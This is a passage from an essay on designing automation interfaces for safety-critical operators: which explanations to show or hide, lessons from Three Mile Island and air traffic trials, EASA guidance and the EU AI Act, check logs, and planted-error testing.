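Neither the questionnaire nor the ratings that aviators gave every 30 seconds during the task showed an effect on workload. Multitasking, monitoring and projection all differed significantly between the displays. According to the report's discussion, the panel made all three worse, but the averages show that it improved them. Only comprehension fell according to both the discussion and the averages.

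The contradiction may come from how the researchers combined their measures. They used principal components analysis, which finds the main patterns of variation in a set of scores. The signs it produces are arbitrary, so an analyst can easily misread the direction of a difference. The averages could also contain an error. Until someone resolves the contradiction, the experiment is weak evidence that a permanent panel increases workload.

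Even without the contradiction, the experiment could not have shown that a button is best, because no session let the aviators open and close the panel. The panel also let them adjust some of the automation's settings, so it gave them extra control as well as information.

Asking aviators for permission had a clearer effect on their comprehension. The researchers measured this by pausing the simulation and asking questions such as which tasks had recently been automatic. Average scores were 0.84 when aviators decided whether to hand over a task and 0.64 when the automation took it without asking. This difference is more than twice the drop associated with the panel. An aviator has to notice a suggestion to accept it, which probably makes the change easier to remember. Requiring a decision may therefore keep operators better informed than adding another display.

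### What could explain the differences

Whether explanations help probably depends partly on how reliable the advice is. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, a 2023 study by Gegoff and colleagues, students knew before each set of missions how reliable the automation would be. Detailed explanations helped them reject wrong advice when reliability was low, but not when it was high. People who expect good advice have less reason to study the charts closely.

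This is discouraging for safety-critical work, where an operator would seldom keep using a program that was wrong a quarter of the time. Students in the vehicle experiments saw a wrong recommendation every four or five missions on average, while an operator whose program is wrong 2% of the time sees one about every fifty diagnoses. If people in the laboratory check a program less when it is highly reliable, a visible explanation may do even less to expose rare errors in a plant, although it could still help operators accept correct advice quickly.

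Time pressure and competing tasks probably matter as well, so a display that saves effort on a quiet shift may not do so in an emergency. The students who found their workload lower with detailed charts had only one task, and the charts did some of its arithmetic. The army panel displayed workload estimates, which did not directly help with fuel, radio calls or warning lights, and it gave people who already had four tasks one more thing to look at. Tatasciore and colleagues also report that, in earlier vehicle experiments, more transparency did not offset the harm caused by severe time pressure or by an additional task.

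Expertise alone does not explain the pattern. The navigators benefited from seeing more of the system's reasoning, but licensed nuclear crews benefited in two of three experiments. Professionals can get more from an explanation because they know what to compare it with, but they may also need it less, as the physicians did in the intensive-care simulation by Festor and colleagues.

Explanations also differ in how plainly they reveal a mistake. A path that runs through the wall of a maze is easier to spot than the missing symbols and slightly wrong numbers in the vehicle experiments. Someone who glances at the chart may notice nothing wrong and may even be reassured by its orderly bars. This would help explain why students who always saw the detail became more inclined to agree.

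The experiments measured different things. A navigator or pilot may score well on situation awareness because the display contains the answers to the questions, yet still accept a bad recommendation, and a student may choose the right vehicle without remembering much about the mission. Tatasciore and colleagues did not measure situation awareness, so their experiments do not show whether people who have to click for an explanation know less about what is happening than people who can always see it.

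## Choosing what to hide in a safety-critical system

A designer has to decide item by item whether an explanation belongs on the screen or behind a button, because the experiments do not settle which is better in general. It helps to ask how much harm could follow if the operator never saw the item, and whether the operator would have time to look for it.

### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, a relief valve in the cooling system of a reactor at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, opened as intended and then failed to close. Coolant escaped through it for more than two hours, and part of the reactor core melted. A light on the control panel showed only whether the valve was receiving the signal to open. When the light went out, the operators assumed that the valve had shut.

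The escaping coolant flowed into a drain tank, and the rising pressure there contradicted the light. But the drain-tank indicators were on a panel behind the main console, so operators had to leave the console to read them. The presidential commission on the accident, chaired by John Kemeny, reported in 1979 that some key indicators were placed where operators could not immediately see them.

The commission also criticised the control room for showing too much. More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes, and the operators had no way to suppress the unimportant ones. Moving every hidden gauge to the main panel would have added to the confusion. The drain-tank readings belonged there more than most, because they could reveal a serious leak that the panel otherwise gave operators no reason to suspect.

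Better placement might not have been enough. The operators did obtain the temperature in the pipe leading from the valve, and it was high. But a small leak had also made it high before the accident, so they did not take it as a sign that the valve was open.

### Clutter and missed information

Hiding an item saves operators from having to read or look past it every time it would appear, but they may not open it on the one occasion when it matters. A rough calculation can compare this benefit with the risk.

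Suppose the sodium program could list the sensors it left out of a diagnosis. The list takes one second to open and two seconds to read, and operators would open it for 40% of diagnoses. Always showing it would add an average of 1.2 seconds of reading per diagnosis and save 0.4 seconds of clicking, so each diagnosis would take 0.8 seconds longer. If reading the list would prevent a mistake in one diagnosis out of 200, and each mistake wastes 600 seconds, always showing it would also save an average of 1.8 seconds, because operators would see it in the 60% of diagnoses where they would not have opened it. The list should therefore be visible. If each mistake wasted only 60 seconds, the saving would be 0.18 seconds, and the list should go behind a button.

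This assumes that operators take in everything on the screen and that they are no more likely to open the list when they need it. Both assumptions favour showing the item. The calculation also treats each item separately. Twenty items might each pass the test but together take 40 seconds to read, and operators would start skipping some. The designer therefore has to test the whole screen and remove the items that contribute least.

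### Information that should never need a click

Some information should stay visible because operators would not know when to ask for it. The clearest case is the state of the system, including what the automation is doing. If the operator accepts the diagnosis and the program stops using TC 117, the screen should keep showing this until someone restores the sensor. Otherwise, an operator who starts a shift four hours later may assume that every sensor is in use. The display should also show measured states where possible and label commands as commands. At Three Mile Island, a light marked "signal to open: off" would have been less misleading.

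Serious alarms should also appear without a click, since their purpose is to draw attention to something the operator has not noticed. One fault can set off dozens of alarms, so the software could show the most serious ones in full and group the rest under a heading with a count, such as "14 related alarms". The software may wrongly include an independent fault in the group, so a new high-priority alarm should always appear separately.

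Operators also need to know when a system is working outside its limits. A permanent list of every limit would be clutter, but a message such as "Flow is below the range this program was tested for" should appear as soon as it applies. Issue 02 of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) concept paper on machine learning, published in March 2024, similarly says that users should receive information about unsafe operating conditions in time to take corrective action. The software can warn only about conditions it can detect, so training has to cover the others.

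Whether to hide low confidence is harder to decide, because the confidence labels in the vehicle-selection experiment led people to reject more correct advice as well as more wrong advice. Low confidence should still be visible when the consequences are serious, provided that tests have shown how often such advice is wrong. An operator learns more from "About four in ten of these diagnoses are wrong" than from "somewhat confident". The confidence field should also stay on the screen when confidence is high, because otherwise an operator could not tell whether a missing field meant high confidence or a fault.

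### Speed and verification

An operator with only seconds to act is unlikely to open anything hidden behind a button, and even a visible explanation may be too long to read. But accepting a recommendation quickly is dangerous when the action is hard to undo. The table gives a starting point for balancing the need for speed against this danger. The "key reading" is the evidence most likely to expose a wrong recommendation, such as the temperature next to TC 117.

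| Time to decide | Action easy to undo | Action hard to undo |
|---|---|---|
| Seconds | Show the advice and the system's state; explain afterwards | Show the key reading beside the advice; cover the reasoning in training |
| Minutes | Offer reasons and evidence on request | Show the key reading; put other evidence one click away |
| Hours | Offer reasons and evidence on request | Require a full check, preferably by two people working separately |

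The second person should reach a conclusion before hearing the first person's, so that neither simply relies on the other.

The top right cell is the most worrying, because one reading cannot expose every error and the operator may have no time to think about it. If tests show that people cannot judge the advice in the time available, asking them to approve it adds little protection. The designer would do better to detect the problem earlier or make the action reversible.

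An interface can sometimes give an operator more time by letting them accept advice provisionally. In the sodium loop, a button might exclude TC 117 for ten minutes and then show the diagnosis again with the latest readings. This suits a busy operator who expects to be free soon. But it leaves them a task for later, and the reminder could arrive during another alarm, so the software should not automatically restore the suspect sensor if nobody responds.

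### Live operation and later study

An operator may need one line of reasoning immediately, while an instructor or investigator can spend hours on the same decision. *Transparency & Explainability in higher levels of automation in the ATM domain*, by Valle, Lema and colleagues, describes trials of both kinds of work in air traffic management (ATM). The trials were part of TAPAS, a European research project, and the participants were operational staff from ENAIRE, Spain's air-traffic service.

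The first prototype helped staff plan traffic a day ahead. It found sectors of airspace where expected traffic exceeded capacity, then delayed flights on the ground or limited their altitude. It treated each flight as an agent that could add up to ten minutes of delay at every ten-minute step of a simulated day. A neural network made the choices, and a decision tree trained to imitate the network supplied the explanations. On a second screen, planners could open the decision tree for a flight or follow the whole solution step by step.

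The planners said the second screen helped them keep track of the situation but showed too much information. They would not consult the algorithm's steps during operations, though they thought this detail would probably be useful in training and certification. They wanted to know more about the results, such as how a solution would affect each sector and how much delay it would save. They already trusted the CASA algorithm, which allocates delays without showing its reasoning, because it solves the imbalances.

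The second prototype, for live control, looked ten minutes ahead for aircraft that would come too close. Its designers expected controllers to have little time to read, so they gave it no separate explanation component. One table showed the aircraft involved, the time left, how close they would come and how severe the conflict was. It also showed whether an earlier instruction had caused the conflict. Another ranked possible instructions by how likely they were to solve the problem.

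The team first put this display on a second screen, then moved it onto the radar display. Controllers found the change very useful because they prefer not to look away from the radar. They said they mainly needed to know which aircraft were in conflict, how long they had, how close the aircraft would come, the best solution, and when the diverted flight should return to its plan. They preferred to see one solution by default, with the option to look for others.

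In their closing guidelines, Valle and colleagues recommend matching the amount of explanation to the time available. Participants valued explanations during training but rarely returned to them once they understood the system's approach. Some solutions were too complex to understand in real time, however well the software explained them. Participants found it more valuable to see what a solution would do before accepting it. Planners also wanted to trace a summary down to the individual flights behind it, which is a good reason to keep that detail available beneath the summary.

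The guidelines are good evidence of what staff are willing to read but weaker evidence of what helps them catch errors, because Valle and colleagues relied on observation, questionnaires and discussions and did not compare decisions made with and without explanations. They concluded that users need to trust the system more than they need explanations, and that trust grows through use. But a long record of good solutions could also make a rare bad one hard to notice. Controllers tended to accept instructions they would not have chosen, as long as these solved the conflict. When the researchers made the most automated version malfunction, the controllers noticed every time and took over, though the researchers had expected this from such well-trained staff.

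The planners' distinction between live and later use still seems sound. Someone certifying the planning tool needs to see how it behaves across many cases, including unusual ones, while an investigator needs to know exactly what it did in one case. The decision tree would not be enough for the investigator, because it only imitates the network that made the decision. The record should include the network's inputs and outputs and the display the planner saw. If a language model writes the explanations, the software should save the original text, because asking the model again later could produce a different account.

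Training can also replace some live explanation. EASA uses the term "latent explainability" for what users learn beforehand about how a system works, which lets them interpret its actions. An operator who knows how PRO-AID uses residuals needs less explanation during a fault. But software changes can make this knowledge outdated, so each significant update should come with new training.

### Operator choice and compulsory checks

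Operators differ in expertise, so it helps to let them choose what to open. The TAPAS controllers could hide columns they did not need, and they found this very useful. But some people never ask for detail, and an operator who hides a column may have forgotten about it months later. A sensible compromise is to let operators hide background detail but always show the system's state, serious alarms and warnings about limits.

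A compulsory check makes sense when an error would be serious and the operator has time to read the explanation. It should apply mainly to actions that remove protection, such as disregarding a sensor or overriding an interlock. An operator who wants to shut down a dangerous plant should not have to read an explanation first, even though an unnecessary shutdown may be expensive.

Making someone open a reading does not ensure that they take it in, as the AutoCAMS experiments showed. The software could instead ask the operator to enter the temperature next to TC 117, which the diagnosis does not reveal, and compare the answer with the actual reading. This takes longer than a click but is harder to do without looking. If it happened twenty times a shift, operators would tire of it and look for ways around it. The software should also have an emergency bypass and record each use, so that designers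 can find out whether the check is getting in the way.

### Stable and adaptive displays

On a stable display, operators learn where to find each item and can quickly notice when something is missing. The layout also matches the one they trained on. But a stable display shows the same amount of detail in an emergency as on a quiet night.

EASA describes three ways to set how much detail an explanation gives. The designer can set a default, users can choose a setting, or the system can adapt to the situation within limits set by the designer. An adaptive system could shorten explanations when alarms are frequent and lengthen them afterwards. But if it hides the neighbouring temperature because the operator is busy, it may remove that evidence just when a wrong diagnosis would do the most harm.

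Adaptive displays are safer when they add information in a reserved space and leave everything else in place. Operators should be able to keep an item open, and the software should not rearrange the screen while they are using it. A shared console should return to the standard layout when the shift changes.

EASA also suggests that the amount of detail may depend on how much users trust the system, since those with high trust may accept a shorter explanation while others may want more. This is a reasonable description of users' preferences, but basing the amount of detail on trust is risky because an operator who trusts the system too much would receive the least information about its mistakes. The consequences of an error and the time available are better reasons for adding or removing detail.

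### European guidance and law

EASA's Issue 02 sets out what the agency anticipates it will expect from companies that want approval for machine-learning systems. It is guidance, and EASA describes its objectives as a first set, not definitive rules. The objectives for explanations matter from Level 1B upwards, the level at which AI helps a person make decisions. The conflict advisory for aircraft A and B would belong there. The relevant objectives are:

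| Objectives | What the applicant should do |
|---|---|
| EXP-10 | Decide how far each output needs explaining |
| EXP-11 and EXP-12 | Make explanations clear and useful for judging whether the output is appropriate |
| EXP-13 and EXP-14 | Set the level of detail and, where the system allows customisation, let users change it |
| EXP-15 and EXP-16 | Decide when explanations appear, and provide them or further detail on request |
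| EXP-17 | Ensure that explanations are valid |
| EXP-18 and EXP-19 | Train users to respond to warnings about limits and confidence, and tell them about unsafe conditions in time |

EXP-16 directly supports explanations on request, but EXP-12 is probably the more demanding objective. A fluent explanation that only restates the diagnosis would not meet EXP-12, because the operator could not use it to judge whether the diagnosis was right. EASA's examples of useful content include the system's goal, the factors it weighed, and the sources of its data. For the conflict advisory, knowing the data sources would help a controller discover that the system was using an old clearance for aircraft C.

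EASA distinguishes between actions that the user needs to know about beforehand and explanations that can wait. For example, a system that can lower an aircraft's landing gear should tell the crew before doing so, because the action changes how the aircraft performs. In a time-critical situation, explaining an action in real time may not help, so the explanation can come later.

The guidance is still developing. On 10 November 2025, EASA published a formal proposal, NPA 2025-07, for detailed specifications on trustworthy AI in aviation. A second proposal will link these specifications to existing aviation rules, according to EASA comments in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, an article for the aviation-training industry. On 3 June 2026, the agency released a proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper for comment until 12 August (EASA, 2026). It extends the guidance to more autonomous systems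 and to techniques such as reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error. Both TAPAS prototypes used that technique. EASA (2026) still described Issue 03 as proposed in a September 2026 paper for aviation regulators in Asia and the Pacific.

Outside aviation, the main European law is the AI Act. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the system's output, disregard or override it, and stop the system. The article does not specify which information should be visible and which available on request.

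Awareness of automation bias is a modest goal, since many participants in the experiments followed wrong advice despite a warning. A provider could take the article more seriously by testing whether operators using the actual interface reject planted errors.

Article 14 does not apply yet. The main duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The Luxembourg business federation FEDIL lists critical infrastructure among the stand-alone uses. A control-room program could fall into that category if it counts as a safety component in the supply of electricity, but it is less clear whether a program that only gives advice would.

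The maker of a cockpit assistant would mainly meet these requirements through aviation rules, because the AI Act amends the EU's basic aviation law and EASA wrote NPA 2025-07 in response to the part of the Act that contains Article 14.

### Using check logs in service

Once a system is in use, designers can use its log of checks to improve it. If operators open the neighbouring temperature in nine out of ten diagnoses, the designer should probably put it on the first screen. The number of recorded checks will then fall because operators no longer have to click to see the temperature, and the analyst should not mistake this for complacency. An item that nobody opens may be useless, but it may also be slow to load or hard to find, so the designer should ask the operators before removing it.

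Logs can also guide training. If a crew checks most diagnoses but skips those about pumps, an instructor could include a wrong pump diagnosis in the next simulator session. Operators could also privately compare their own records with the average for similar faults.

In its September paper, EASA said that a software tool used by an approved aviation organisation may not need formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. If people rely on the output in safety-related work without verifying it, the tool should be qualified to a level that matches the risk. Regulators could also use a check log to test whether the verification happens. If staff fully check only 60% of the outputs, the organisation cannot claim that they verify all of them.

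The same log can also be used for surveillance. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, told Halldale that pilots' operational data needs protection from punitive and commercial use, and that organisations should use it only with pilots' collective consent. EASA told Halldale that its proposal would require organisations to keep traceable records for oversight, investigations and safety improvement. These aims can conflict, because an employer can discipline someone using the same record that an investigator uses to understand an accident.

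Blaming one operator would be especially unfair when most colleagues work the same way. Suppose an operator accepts a wrong diagnosis without opening the sensor readings, and the log shows that 19 out of 20 colleagues usually skip them for that kind of fault. Disciplining that operator would leave the other 19 doing the same thing. The readings may take too long to open, or managers may have praised fast decisions before this error.

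If managers reward a high score, operators may also start opening readings just to raise their score. If a plant requires everyone to open all four necessary readings, an operator can open each for half a second and score 100%. The plant could require four seconds per reading, but operators could just wait. At 1,000 diagnoses a year, that would take more than four hours of each operator's time without ensuring that they read anything. The log would also become useless for research.

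The best safeguard is to keep check scores out of pay, promotion and routine discipline. European rules require airlines' flight-data monitoring programmes to be non-punitive and to protect the source of the data. A plant could follow the same principle by letting only a small safety team see operators' names and giving managers only grouped results. Removing names may not be enough in a control room with five operators, because anyone with the shift schedule could work out who made each decision. The plant would need to combine results over longer periods. It should also agree in advance who can see an individual's record after an accident, because promises made afterwards will not reassure operators.

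### Planting errors safely

An organisation that wants to plant errors should start in a full simulator, where operators can work through recorded faults mixed with altered ones and an instructor can explain each error afterwards. But operators may check more carefully in a simulator because they expect a test.

Airports test security officers during live work with threat image projection, in which software inserts a picture of a weapon or bomb into the X-ray image of a real bag, then tells the officer it was a test. This keeps officers practised at spotting rare threats and measures how many they find. It differs from planting a wrong diagnosis because the software falsifies the evidence rather than giving the officer wrong advice to resist. It is also fairly easy to keep the test from affecting the real screening, since the officer can look at the real image again before releasing the bag.

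Containing a planted diagnosis in a working plant would be much harder. The software would have to intercept the operator's decision before it affected any equipment and immediately reveal the test. It would also have to end the test if the operator touched a related control or a real alarm sounded. Someone else with the power to cancel the test should watch the plant throughout, and the software should remove the false diagnosis from the maintenance record. Operators should know that tests happen but not when, and they should treat every diagnosis as real. Even then, a planted diagnosis could distract someone at the wrong moment, so a plant should try such tests only after simulator trials and an independent safety review.

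In some work, there is no safe point at which to intervene. An air traffic controller gives instructions to pilots by radio, so software cannot retract a wrong instruction once the controller has spoken. Planted conflict advisories should therefore be used only in a simulator.

A few tests would give only a rough estimate of any one operator's reliance. If an operator accepts 5 of 20 planted errors, the acceptance rate is 25%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 49%. Planting many more errors would narrow the interval but could make operators too suspicious of good advice. Combining results across a crew partly avoids this problem and gives managers less reason to judge individuals on a handful of tests.
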